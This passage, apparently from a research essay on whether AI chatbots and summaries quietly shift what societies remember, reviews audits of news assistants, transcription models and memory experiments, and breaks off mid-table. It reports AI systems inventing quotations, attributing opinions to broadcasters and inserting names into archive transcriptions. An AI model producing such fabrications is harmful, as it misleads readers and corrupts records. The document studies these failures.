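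The moral framing varied as well. When the subject was violence against Ukrainians, more than 60% of Bing Chat's answers in Ukrainian included a moral judgement, but none of its answers in English did. Bard's moral lessons, however, had much the same form in all three languages. They usually came at the end and often described the events as a dark chapter in history.

The researchers collected these answers in September 2023, so the error rates describe products that the companies have since replaced. They asked each question only once per application and language, so some of the differences may be due to chance, especially within single topics. But the gaps between languages are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI gives everyone the same version of the past. The researchers conclude that text systems make misrepresentation more varied, and note that studies of image generators have found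 the opposite.

Newer models also differed in an art project in Vienna. Jahrmann, Brandstetter and Glasauer (2025), in *ROBOPSY PL[AI]*, had models run a role-playing game about the 1936 murder of the philosopher Moritz Schlick, and compared 115 opening scenes from nine of them. Claude named Schlick in every scene, while Gemini never named him. Only four mentioned Kurt Schuschnigg, the Austrian chancellor at the time, and Llama included people who were already dead.

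The models also disagreed about why a former student had killed Schlick, which historians still debate. ChatGPT stressed right-wing ideology during a game, while Grok attributed the murder to personal and psychological motives when the researchers gave it the transcript to check. The disagreement may partly reflect these different tasks. Under the game's instructions, the models also had to hold back the murder until later, so a name missing from an opening scene doesn't necessarily mean there is a gap in what a model can say about 1936.

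Claude's scenes nevertheless closely resembled one another, as did Mistral Large's. This suggests how both sides could be partly right. If most people in a town use the same chatbot in the same language, they may well receive a standard account, while people across the border receive another. That would fit Halbwachs's view that each group has its own memory.

### Is the view too flexible?

The general view that collective memory depends on its media would hold whether AI models all produced the same story or nine different ones, so neither outcome can test it. Researchers could check some of the theory's claims, such as the eighty-year limit on living memory. But the theory rarely predicts how large an effect a new medium should have, or how soon.

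Its defenders can answer that the concepts are meant to direct attention. In *History as Social Memory*, the historian Peter Burke concedes that a term like "social memory" can make an abstraction look like a thing, but he adds that without such terms scholars might overlook how groups influence what their members think. That is a fair defence of the vocabulary, but other researchers still have to measure the influence.

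The view does suggest a better comparison for any such measurement, between the chatbot and the sources it replaces. In the council example, the true courtesy score for 2030 was 100 and the chatbot gave 90. The chatbot brought residents closer to the truth if neighbours and old newspapers would have led them to believe 85, but it did harm if those sources would have led them to believe 98. The Ukrainian audit compares chatbots with historians, which shows how often the chatbots were wrong, but not whether people in Lviv or Warsaw would have got better answers from their grandparents, their schoolbooks or a search engine.

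A more serious worry is that if people construct every account of the past, no baseline may count as wrong. Burke rejects this relativism because some investigators are better informed or more judicious than others, even though all of them see the past through the categories of their own time. Aleida Assmann likewise holds that "history corrects memory." In her account, memory gives historians testimony and a sense of what matters, and historians test what people remember against the evidence. This reply is convincing as long as historians can reach evidence that doesn't come from the medium they are checking.

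## The view that records will hold and AI will make them easier to check

Sceptics of the hidden-drift argument think that anyone who wants to check a chatbot has plenty of evidence that the chatbot hasn't influenced. They accept that chatbots make mistakes about the past, but argue that a society with dated records, rival AI companies and cheap tools for reading old documents can notice slow change better than any earlier society could. They add that people who predicted that memory would be ruined have usually exaggerated.

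### Records outside the models

Updating a chatbot doesn't change the council transcripts of 2030, and a single surviving copy is enough to correct any number of wrong answers. An enormous amount of text also survives from earlier centuries. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of about 54 billion tokens (words and word fragments) of English text from 1700 to 1913. Most came from books in Harvard's library, and some from trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and from Hansard, which reports debates in the British Parliament. Anyone who wonders how MPs addressed one another in 1860 can read Hansard instead of asking a chatbot.

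The argument is strongest for records that people made before AI existed. If the council's clerk lets an AI system write the minutes, the archive will hold a dated record that already contains the system's choice of words. Dates can also mislead. Luo and colleagues found that their library data dated some journals by the year the series began, so a volume that mentioned the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 was treated as published before 1913.

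### What disagreement between models can catch

Several companies sell competing models, so an error that only one model makes should stand out when people compare the models' answers. Averaging the answers does little to improve accuracy, because models share so many errors, but people can use disagreements between models to decide what to check.

*When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly* describes a test of using disagreements between AI models to find transcription errors in about 10,000 words of English handwriting from the 18th and 19th centuries. Google's Gemini 3 Pro made 139 errors in transcribing them, not counting capitals and punctuation. Two other models transcribed the same pages, and their versions differed from Gemini's in 374 places. Checking those places against images of the pages exposed 106 of the errors, or 76%, and a person had to review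 only 4% of the text.

The other 33 errors stayed hidden because all three models had made the same mistake. About a third of these were modernized spellings, such as "Moose" where the writer had put "Mooss". These are trivial, but they are a small example of the kind of error the hidden-drift argument depends on, because they make the past look more like the present and comparing models doesn't reveal them. The method also requires the page, because without it the 374 differences would have shown only that at least one model was wrong in each place.

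### Reading archives with AI

Archives hold vast numbers of documents that nobody has transcribed, so no one can search them by word. Older transcription software first finds the lines on a page, then recognizes the characters. A vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, transcribes the page directly, using language patterns learned in training to help with faint or ambiguous letters.

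Researchers usually measure a transcription's accuracy by its character error rate, which is the number of character substitutions, deletions and insertions needed to correct it, divided by the number of characters in the original. Reading "courtesy" as "curtesy" is one error in eight characters, or 12.5%. The word error rate is higher, because one wrong letter makes the whole word count as an error.

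*Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it's a Bitter Lesson* reports that in late 2025 Gemini 3 got 1.67% of characters wrong on the same English documents, or 0.69% not counting errors in capitalization and punctuation. Transkribus, the best-known specialized program, typically gets about 8% wrong on English documents unless users train it on samples. Gemini cost about one cent a page, so a local history society could transcribe 5,000 pages for about $50.

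Other collections are much harder for AI to read. Boillet, Tarride and Kermorvant (2026), in *METATR*, dispute the claim that AI has solved text recognition. They tested 16 systems on 453 images, many of historical documents, in 29 languages. *ATHAAR* (2026) covers medieval scientific manuscripts in Arabic. *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026) found no ready-made model useful for medieval court rolls, so the researchers trained their own and had Gemini correct its output.

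| Documents | Best error rate |
|---|---|
| English handwriting, 18th and 19th centuries | 1.67% of characters |
| Printed pages in *METATR* | 17.6% of characters |
| Handwritten pages in *METATR* | 28.5% of characters |
| Arabic manuscripts in *ATHAAR* | 16.3% to 21.7% of characters, depending on the test |
| Medieval English court rolls | 12% of words |

A low error rate can also hide serious mistakes. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) tested open models on 175 pages from an archive of Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. The best model's median error rate per page was 1.72%, but a few very bad pages raised its average to 11.17%. Some models added people to lists of names, or replaced one person or country with another, even where the page was easy to read. Most filled unreadable patches with plausible words, despite instructions to mark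 such text as illegible. A wrong name barely changes the error rate but matters a great deal to someone using the archive to identify victims.

The test on English handwriting found no invented text of this kind, so the problem depends on the model and the documents. Even there, in 61% of its errors, Gemini replaced what was on the page with something more probable. An archive that publishes AI transcriptions therefore needs to keep the page images beside them.

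With that precaution, the sceptics have a strong case. *Medieval Handwriting Recognition Workflow* describes how a researcher used AI in 2026 to transcribe and translate entire medieval registers that nobody had transcribed at scale. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, in *History LLMs*, report on a project that uses AI to extract religious language from British wills written between 1300 and 1850 to measure changes in sincere belief. Few people could have read enough wills to set such a baseline by hand.

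### Models trained only on old texts

Transcribed old documents can also serve as training text. Ordinary models are trained on later text that describes how history turned out, and Göttlich and colleagues argue that no prompt can fully remove this hindsight. They compare such a model to a historian studying the Munich Agreement of 1938 who can't forget the war that followed. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a modern model to behave as if its knowledge stopped earlier doesn't work reliably. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) also found that showing a modern model examples of period prose did not make it write convincingly in that style.

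Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on text from before a set date. Göttlich and colleagues built Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a larger model trained on English text from before 1931. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a model trained on Polish text from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes one trained on classical Chinese.

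To check whether later knowledge has leaked in, researchers measure how much descriptions of dated events surprise the model:

surprise = −log₂(*P*) / *L*

*P* is the probability that the model gives to the description, and *L* is the description's length in bytes (roughly, characters). If a model's training data contains nothing from after its cutoff date, surprise should rise for events after that date. Luo and colleagues found this rise in their own model, whose cutoff is 1913, while a modern model's surprise stayed fairly flat. When they asked about events directly, the better-informed version of their model gave the right year and correct details for 6.2% of events before the cutoff and 0.1% of those after it. The 0.1% figure is only limited evidence that no later text leaked in, because the model also got few of the earlier events right.

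Talkie has more knowledge, but it also has more information from after its cutoff. Its training texts should end in 1930, yet it contains facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues also found that modern AI transcription systems tend to insert modern facts into old texts, which can contaminate the material that researchers want to use as a baseline.

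Talkie's answers don't represent 1930 either. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen asked it 100 times what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. One answer gave James Buchanan as the current US president and Abraham Lincoln as his likely successor. Breen thinks such models can suggest new ways to approach the sources but can't replace reading them.

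*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) is the best test so far of how well models represent the past. It uses 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. The model Talkie did best when the test measured the probability each model assigned to the authentic answers, while commercial models did best when the models had to write their own answers. On the hardest writing tasks, the top score was 71.7, on a scale where authentic passages average 90.

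Underwood and colleagues noticed that modern models exaggerate the past, using too many thees and thous and making women too pious. A reader who relied on them would think manners had changed more than they have. Like the errors in the weather ratings, this error exaggerates change instead of hiding it.

Researchers could eventually use period models to study manners directly. Underwood and colleagues suggest taking advice from a 1910 conduct book and asking how probable each statement would have been at other dates. They say no model is yet good enough for this. If a model's weights are public, though, anyone who keeps a copy can repeat the same test on it in 2050.

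### Earlier fears about memory

People have long worried about new media. *The cost of saving* recalls that Socrates, in Plato's *Phaedrus*, warned that writing would weaken memory and give only the appearance of wisdom, and that the printing press raised similar fears. Sceptics could add the more recent forecast that personalization would confine people to "filter bubbles" of agreeable views. Writing and print changed what people memorized, but they also produced the records that sceptics now rely on.

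The closest precedent for AI is the "Google effect", the idea that people remember less when they can look things up. In 2011, the psychologist Betsy Sparrow and colleagues reported four experiments on it in *Science*. *No conclusive evidence* summarizes the results as showing that people who expected to have later access to information remembered less of it but were better at remembering where to find it. Sparrow and colleagues also reported that hard questions made people think of computers. They tested this with a version of the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a printed word and tend to slow down if they are already thinking about what the word means.

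*No conclusive evidence* repeated the Stroop part but could not confirm its result, which leaves open whether saving information weakens memory for it. A 2017 review, *Smartphones and Cognition*, called the evidence for effects of mobile devices on memory and knowledge limited. More recently, *Digital amnesia* found that people remembered artworks much less well after taking screenshots of them than after just looking at them, and *The cost of saving* concluded that the old concerns are "not entirely unfounded".

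The sceptics are right that memory survived the search engine, but that is less reassuring than it seems. Remembering where to find a fact is a good substitute for remembering the fact only if it will still be there next time, as it would be in a bound volume. Someone who remembers only that they can ask a chatbot may get a different figure next year and have no memory of the old one to compare it with.

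### Is undetectable drift an empty claim?

The sceptics' sharpest objection is that no result could count against the claim that AI shifts what societies remember as normal, so the claim gives no basis for predicting what researchers will find. If researchers look for drift in the courtesy of council debates and find it, the drift was detectable. If they find none, a believer can say that AI has hidden it.

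This objection succeeds against the strong version of the hidden-drift argument. The weak version, in which people notice change late, makes two predictions that could fail. One is that AI answers will make the past look more like the present than dated records do. Researchers can test such predictions, as Underwood and colleagues showed by measuring the gap between AI writing and authentic passages, although the caricature they describe makes the past look less like the present.

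The other prediction is that people who rely on AI will have less accurate beliefs about the past than people who don't. Comparing existing users with non-users could mislead, because users tend to be younger and have fewer memories of their own. It would be better to assign people at random. For example, 500 residents could use a chatbot to estimate how courteous the debates of 2030 were, while another 500 used any sources except AI. Researchers could then see which group came closer to the true score.

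Such experiments also need people whose beliefs AI hasn't already shaped. These people are still easy to find, but if nearly everyone comes to rely on AI, and the writers of newspapers and schoolbooks do too, the group without the chatbot will no longer be a reliable comparison.

### The shell-game reply

One defender of the hidden-drift argument, a researcher who argues that AI could gradually disempower people, says that listeners often play a shell game, answering a concern about one institution by pointing to another. When they hear that AI may weaken people's economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute income. If the state may become less responsive, they expect culture and democratic institutions to step in. If culture may drift too, they look to the economy or government. Each answer is reasonable, but each relies on an institution that faces the same pressure.

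A newspaper editor may trust the archive to preserve the past, the archivist may trust the statistical office, and the statistician may trust journalists to notice a suspicious figure. If all three rely on the same AI model, they may all miss the same drift in a baseline, in the same way that similar AI judges accept the same false claims.

The researcher calls these observations subjective, and they concern how people argue, so they can't show that any particular archive will fail. Some critics reply that the scenario is too vague and reasonably ask for detailed examples of how institutions would break down. An archivist who says the statistical office's records will stay reliable may be right. Finding out requires examining each safeguard and what it shares with the others.

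### Where the three views part

| Disputed point | Hidden drift | Memory studies | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in AI news summaries and answers | They lean in one direction | They matter only in comparison with the media that AI replaces | People can find and correct them |
| Effects on what people remember | Errors stay in memory | Every medium reshapes memory | Earlier fears were mostly overstated |
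| Personalization | A shared account hides shared errors | Groups keep their own versions of the past | Competing accounts expose errors |
| State influence on models | States can shift many people's baselines at once | States have long shaped memory, for example through schoolbooks | Models from other countries reveal the bias |
| Survival of the web record | The originals disappear or change | Archives have always been selective | Enough dated copies survive |
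| Models as measuring tools | Changes in the tool hide changes in society | The categories people measure with also change | Testing the tool on old texts reveals its errors |
| Independence of official records | Institutions come to rely on the same AI | Institutions have always chosen what to record | Published methods and legal safeguards protect them |

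## How far AI news summaries and answers depart from their sources

People on both sides of the debate about hidden drift accept that AI systems often get the news wrong. But most tests measure only how often errors occur, and their effect on baselines depends on whether they tend to err in the same direction.

### The broadcasters' test

In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked four AI assistants questions about the news and had journalists evaluate the answers. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the test with the BBC. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Poor sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers, while 20% had significant problems with accuracy and 14% lacked important context.

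The broadcasters all asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions, using 14 languages between them. The organizers had picked the questions, which included "Who is the Pope?" and "Is climate change getting better?", from real audience searches. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its reporting where possible. The shared questions produced 2,709 answers to mark, and local questions that some broadcasters added brought the total to just over 3,000.

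The 271 journalists did not know which assistant had written an answer, and they judged it by the facts as they stood on that day. They checked whether the answer and any quotations in it were accurate, and whether its sources supported its claims. They also looked for opinions presented as facts, views wrongly attributed to their own broadcaster, and gaps that would confuse a non-expert. They rated each of these as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. Significant issues appeared in 45% of answers, and 81% had an issue of some kind.

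The 45% includes answers with correct facts but no links to their sources, so it is not a rate of false answers. Gemini also raises the figure, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers and significant problems of some kind in 76%. Across the other three assistants, about a third of answers had a significant problem. All four had similar rates of significant accuracy problems, between 18% and 22%. The overall accuracy figure of 20% is more useful for anyone worried about baselines, though a missing source makes a wrong figure harder to trace.

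The BBC had run a similar test on its own in December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of answers tested by the BBC that had a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, chance is unlikely to explain that fall. Accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be chance, and ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy. The assistants got much better at separating opinion from fact, with significant problems dropping from 12% of answers to 3%. The comparison is rough because the BBC changed its questions and moved from paid versions of some assistants to free ones.

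The study's main weakness is that broadcasters were judging how AI companies had used the broadcasters' own work. Broadcasters compete with AI assistants for attention, and the EBU used the results to call for regulation and more control over how AI companies use news. Hiding the assistants' names prevents journalists from favouring one company, but not from being harsh on all of them. Staff at each broadcaster rechecked every significant problem, but they had the same interest in the outcome.

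The scores also varied widely, with significant problems in 26% of answers in one set of marks and 67% in another. Some of that gap may come from the assistants' weaker command of some languages, and some from stricter marking. An outside panel could have separated the two by re-marking a sample. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their sites also lifted the blocks for the test, which may have given the assistants better material than usual and made the share of answers with problems lower than it normally would be.

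The error rates apply to the products of mid-2025, and AI companies have since replaced the models. ChatGPT, for example, ran on GPT-4o during the test and had moved to GPT-5 by the time the report appeared.

### Newer evidence

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has begun testing chatbots continuously. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put the same questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The chatbots answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the central false claims behind the most sensitive ones. But they repeatedly gave old information as current and left out caveats. Some applied a rule from one part of the UK to the whole country.

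In October 2026, before the US midterm elections, the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven AI systems on practical questions about voting. It found that 13.9% of the answers were outdated or inaccurate and 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of reporting by the US broadcaster NPR, adds that Claude and Copilot produced three-quarters of the clear errors. Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of the findings. If the errors were that concentrated, comparing several systems should have exposed many of them, as the sceptics expect.

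*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), the largest test, covered 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026. Overviews appeared for only 13.7% of all searches, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions and 55.5% of those beginning with "is". Someone who types "is burglary worse than it used to be" therefore has a roughly even chance of getting one.

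The researchers used a language model to split the Overviews into 98,020 separate claims and compare each with the full text of the cited pages. Two people then checked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98. In the other two cases, the model had been too lenient.

About one claim in nine had no support in the sources the Overview cited, as Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, reported. The exact figure is 11.0%, and most of it consists of claims that the cited pages simply didn't mention:

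| Result of the check | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Cited pages support the claim, at least in general terms | 89.0% |
| Cited pages do not mention it | 7.0% |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Cited pages conflict with one another | 1.4% |

A claim that no cited page mentions may still be true. Xu and colleagues could not read the social media posts that many Overviews cite. If those posts supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the share of unsupported claims would fall to about 5.3%. Live weather figures also failed the check because the forecast pages had changed by the time the researchers' program read them. On health and politics, the sources supported about 94% of claims.

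A claim can also pass this check and be out of date. One Overview gave 10:30 p.m. as the expected end of the 2026 Oscars. The cited page with that time was about the 2025 ceremony, but the researchers counted the claim as loosely supported because another page gave the usual running time. In the EBU test, Copilot answered a question about bird flu by stating that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. That claim would probably have passed as well. A high rate of supported claims is therefore weak evidence that an answer has its dates right.

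### Scattered errors and identical errors

Suppose each of 100 towns had 1,000 burglaries in 1995 and has 800 now. In every town, 1,000 residents ask a chatbot for the 1995 figure. The table compares three errors the chatbot could make.

| Wrong answers | Average answer for 1995 | Apparent fall since 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in every town, half of them 200 too high and half 200 too low | About 1,000 | About 200 |
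| 3% in every town, all of them 200 too low | 994 | 194 |
| All answers in three towns, all of them 200 too low | 800 in those towns, 1,000 elsewhere | None in those towns, 200 elsewhere |

The scattered errors leave a fifth of residents wrong about 1995, but most of their neighbours could correct them. These errors also nearly cancel, so a town's average typically misses the true figure by only about 3 burglaries. If 3% of answers contain the same error instead, the average is 6 too low however many people ask. That is twice as far off with less than a sixth as many wrong answers, though it would hardly change anyone's view of a fall of 200.

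The same 3% error rate would still look excellent overall, but it does serious damage when all the errors are about three towns. Residents there see no decline, and because they all received the same figure, they have no disagreement to alert them to the mistake.

Errors in the EBU test were more common on some questions than others. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. For the climate question, which asks directly about a trend, the figure was 38%. But the ratings don't show whether the wrong answers to a question agreed with each other. Fifty answers with different false death tolls would be rated the same as fifty that gave the same false number, though only the second set would give people a shared false baseline.

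### Outdated facts

Some errors do lean in a consistent direction, because they present old information as current. In the BBC's first test, according to the technology news site DIGIT, ChatGPT named Rishi Sunak as prime minister five months after he left office, and Nicola Sturgeon as Scotland's first minister nearly two years after she left. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope, more than a month after his death. Copilot gave the date he died in the same answer. The consumer organization Which? found that ChatGPT sent people with lost pensions to an advice service that no longer exists.

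These errors make the present look like the recent past, so they hide part of any steady change, for better or worse. In the council example, a chatbot that always describes the present using two-year-old reports will give the 2050 score as 82 instead of 80, so the fall since 2030 will look like 18 points instead of 20. If courtesy had been rising at the same rate, the rise would also look two points smaller than it was.

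This fits the hidden-drift argument better than the errors in the weather ratings and the period writing, which exaggerated change. But the effect is limited, because a chatbot that stays two years behind hides only two points, however long the decline goes on. People still notice the decline, but two years late. A chatbot could hide much more if the lag grew or if it kept repeating one widely copied figure long after newer ones had appeared.

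Searching the web doesn't reliably remove the lag, since a search can return old pages as well as new ones. In the EBU test, the Finnish broadcaster Yle observed that assistants often combined articles from different dates into one account. An assistant asked how something has changed could therefore compare a figure from 2019 with one from 2023 and describe the result as the situation today.

It is hard to say how often this happens. The 13.9% in the voting test combines outdated answers with answers that were wrong for other reasons, and an old registration deadline is not a baseline for what people consider normal. The evidence shows that outdated answers recur across products and years, but not how far out of date they are on average, which the argument depends on.

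### Lost qualifications

Summaries also drop the conditions that make a claim true. In the EBU test, ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or about 11%. Scientists had enough information to study only 29 of the 219 in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%. The answer took the 25 and the 219 from the source but left out the 29, which gave nearly the opposite impression.

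Medical answers have the same fault. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which the vast majority of AI Overviews about pregnancy and baby care left out basic medical safeguards.

Losing a qualification usually makes a claim broader or more certain than its source, but it can shift a baseline in either direction. The missing 29 made the influence of climate change look small. Some assistants answering questions about the Myanmar earthquake mentioned a possible toll of 10,000 or more without making clear that this was an early estimate by the US Geological Survey, which could make the disaster look worse than it was.

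In comparisons of statistics over time, the most important caveat is often that the counting method changed. If every chatbot drew on the same bulletin and left out that caveat, the omission could mislead a whole country for years. Researchers could measure how often chatbots omit it by asking them about trends in statistical series that span a known change in method, then counting how many answers mention the change.

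### Altered framing

A summary can keep the facts but change the tone. Alessa and colleagues tested six models on material that included 1,000 electronics reviews. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that the models' summaries changed the sentiment of the original reviews in 26.5% of cases. This figure shows frequent distortion, but not whether the summaries tended to be more positive or more negative than the reviews. Product reviews are also full of opinion, so they have more sentiment to distort than a police bulletin does.

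They also found that the models relied too heavily on the beginning of a text, which may matter more for news. Reporters usually put the latest development first and leave earlier figures and history for later paragraphs, so a summary with this bias would tend to keep the current figure and omit the past one. The reader would learn that burglary rose 4% this year but not that it had halved since 1995. The finding comes from reviews and interviews, so extending it to news is an inference, but such a bias would recur in article after article.

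In the EBU test, 6% of the answers that used a broadcaster's material had significant problems with added opinions, and Gemini's rate was 11%. ChatGPT, for example, called President Trump's methods for setting tariffs "simplistic" and "flawed" and attributed the criticism to the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word. Anyone who later used such answers as a record of how broadcasters wrote in 2025 would think the broadcasters were more opinionated than they were.

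The framing sometimes differed between answers. ChatGPT's answer to Radio-Canada described Trump's trade war as aimed mainly at Canada and Mexico, while Perplexity's answer to VRT described it as aimed mainly at the European Union. Each answer fits its audience's sense of being the main target, and the two would not spread the same error worldwide.

### How human journalism compares

Journalists also drop caveats and repeat old figures. The EBU concedes that all news organizations occasionally make errors like these, but nobody in the study assessed human-written news by the same criteria, so there is no human error rate to compare with the 45% or the 20%. In a fair comparison, reviewers would assess AI answers and short pieces by reporters on the same questions without knowing which were which.

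Some of the assistants' errors probably began in human reporting. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as denouncing a "stupid trade war", but he had called the tariffs "a very stupid thing to do". Radio-Canada noted that several news outlets had paraphrased his remark as an attack on a "stupid" trade war, and thought the invented quotation probably came from those paraphrases.

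News organizations have an established way to correct themselves in public. When an NPR story about chatbots and voting gave the wrong employer for a researcher it quoted, NPR added a correction. A reader who finds the story in 2050 can find the correction with it. A chatbot's answer usually exists only in one person's conversation, so there is no public copy to correct, and the person who read it is unlikely to hear that it was wrong.

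In August, Full Fact (2026) reported that several models gave misinformation about fake content and false claims circulating online, both before and after Full Fact published its fact checks. Readers can check an answer by opening the pages it cites, but AI summaries seem to make them less likely to open any page. Xu and colleagues cite a randomized field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%.

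## Whether reading an AI summary changes what people remember

An error in an AI summary can shift a person's baseline only if the person remembers it. The argument about hidden drift therefore assumes that people remember what AI systems report, perhaps even when it conflicts with what they saw themselves. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how later accounts of an event alter people's memories of it. In the past few years, several teams have repeated the classic experiments with AI systems supplying the false details.

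### How a later account changes a memory

In 1974 the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going. People gave higher estimates when the question used the verb "smashed" than when it used a milder one such as "hit", as SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) recounts. A week later, Loftus and Palmer asked whether there had been any broken glass. The films showed none, but 16 of the 50 people who had heard "smashed" remembered seeing some, compared with 7 of the 50 who had heard "hit".

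In what psychologists call the misinformation effect, information that people meet after an event changes what they later report about it. Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns tested this in 1978, in experiments with 1,242 people who watched slides of a car hitting a pedestrian at a junction. Some people saw a stop sign and then answered a question that mentioned a yield (give-way) sign, or the other way round. In the best-known of these experiments, 75% of those who had received accurate information later picked the right slide, compared with 41% of those who had received misleading information. The misleading question reduced accuracy more when people received it just before the test than straight after the slides, probably because their memory of the sign had faded by then. If so, older memories, including those of what used to be normal, should be easier to distort.

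Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza objected in 1985 that these results didn't prove that any memory had changed. A person who never noticed the sign would choose the one the experimenter mentioned later. McCloskey and Zaragoza changed the test so that people chose between the original item and a new one nobody had mentioned, and the misled people did about as well as everyone else. Later experiments with this kind of test found a small but real loss of memory.

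The dispute over whether the original memory survives makes little difference to the baseline a resident reports, which will be wrong either way. It does affect the remedy, because an old photograph or newspaper might bring back a memory that has survived.

Omissions can also affect memory. In 2007 Alexandru Cuc, Jonathan Koppel and William Hirst described socially shared forgetting, in which details left out of a retelling become harder for the listener to recall. Suppose two neighbours attend a council meeting that includes a row over parking and a vote on the library. One later describes the row to the other but leaves out the apology that followed. The listener will tend to find the apology harder to recall than details of the library vote, which neither of them mentioned. The usual explanation is that the listener silently recalls the events along with the speaker, and that recalling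 some details suppresses related ones. A partial retelling can therefore make an omitted detail harder to remember than not discussing the subject at all.

A summary is also a partial retelling, but reading one may not cause the same forgetting. In experiments, this forgetting usually occurs when people actively recall the mentioned details, and much less when they only see those details again. Someone who skims a summary may not recall anything while reading it.

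### The crash video experiment

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, updated the 1978 experiment. They used two 25-second animated videos in which a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian. One video has a stop sign and the other a yield sign.

The researchers first asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to summarize each video five times, which produced 20 summaries. The prompt asked for at least 300 words, with no speculation or invented facts. Every summary had between 7 and 21 mistakes, and 19 of the 20 failed to mention that the car hit the pedestrian. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the details the researchers had listed as central, and 60% of the summaries added something that wasn't in the video, such as an extra car. The test used only two short animations and one prompt, so these figures can't serve as a general error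 rate for AI video summaries.

The final analysis of the memory experiment included 328 US adults. Each watched one of the videos and, 24 to 48 hours later, read a summary of it that gave either the right sign or the wrong one. They then answered 12 two-choice questions about the video. Among people who had read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who had read a misleading one, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

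The gap of 39 points is close to the 34 points that Loftus and colleagues found in 1978, when the false detail came from a person's question, which suggests that AI authorship adds little to the effect. The Russian medical journalist Хусаинов (2026), in *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях* ("Faulty AI summaries can distort memories of events"), reports further evidence for this. The researchers told some people that an AI system had written the summary and others that a professional transcriber had. Among those who read a misleading summary, 46.3% of the first group and 43.4% of the second got the sign right, too small a difference to rule out chance. Knowing that a text comes from AI doesn't seem to protect a reader's memory.

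The 39-point difference is larger than the harm from a misleading summary, because an accurate summary also reminds people what they saw. Suppose that after a day or two, 40% of people still remember the sign and the rest guess. Without a summary, 70% would answer correctly (the 40% who remember, plus half of the other 60%). On that assumption, the accurate summary raised the score by about 14 points and the misleading one lowered it by about 25. Comparing only the two kinds of summary can't show how much of the difference actually came from each.

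The researchers made the misleading summaries by editing an AI-written one. They removed the sentences about details that differed between the videos and inserted AI-written text from other summaries, so that people who had seen a stop sign read about a yield sign. Because this changed the sign while keeping the rest of the text steady, they can say that the false detail caused the false answers. But they can't tell from this experiment how often the errors AI systems make on their own would mislead people. SmarterArticles argues that this caveat matters less than it seems, because the 20 unedited summaries had plenty of similar mistakes. That is partly right, since 65% of them got at least one central event wrong. However, the most striking fault was the missing collision, which is much harder to overlook than a swapped road sign. A reader who had watched the crash might well notice the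 omission and stop trusting the summary.

The experiment provides only slight evidence about the effect of omissions. The summaries didn't mention the time of day, yet 96.6% of people correctly remembered that the crash happened in daylight. People averaged 91.4% on the 11 questions that weren't about the sign. They clearly hadn't forgotten the video, but the questions were easy and had only two options, and socially shared forgetting shows up best when people have to recall details unaided. The effect of omissions is worth testing separately if AI systems regularly leave out the central event, as 19 of these summaries did.

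### Conversations, pictures and police reports

A chatbot can also respond to what a person claims to remember. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. Three groups then answered 25 questions, one on a form, one with a chatbot that used fixed lines, and one with a chatbot run by a language model. A control group went straight to the memory test. Five of the questions contained a false detail. One, for example, asked about a camera where the robbers had dropped off their car, although they had arrived on foot. The table gives the share of the five false details that people in each group later reported as true.

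| Group | Straight away | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with fixed lines | 26.8% | 28.4% |
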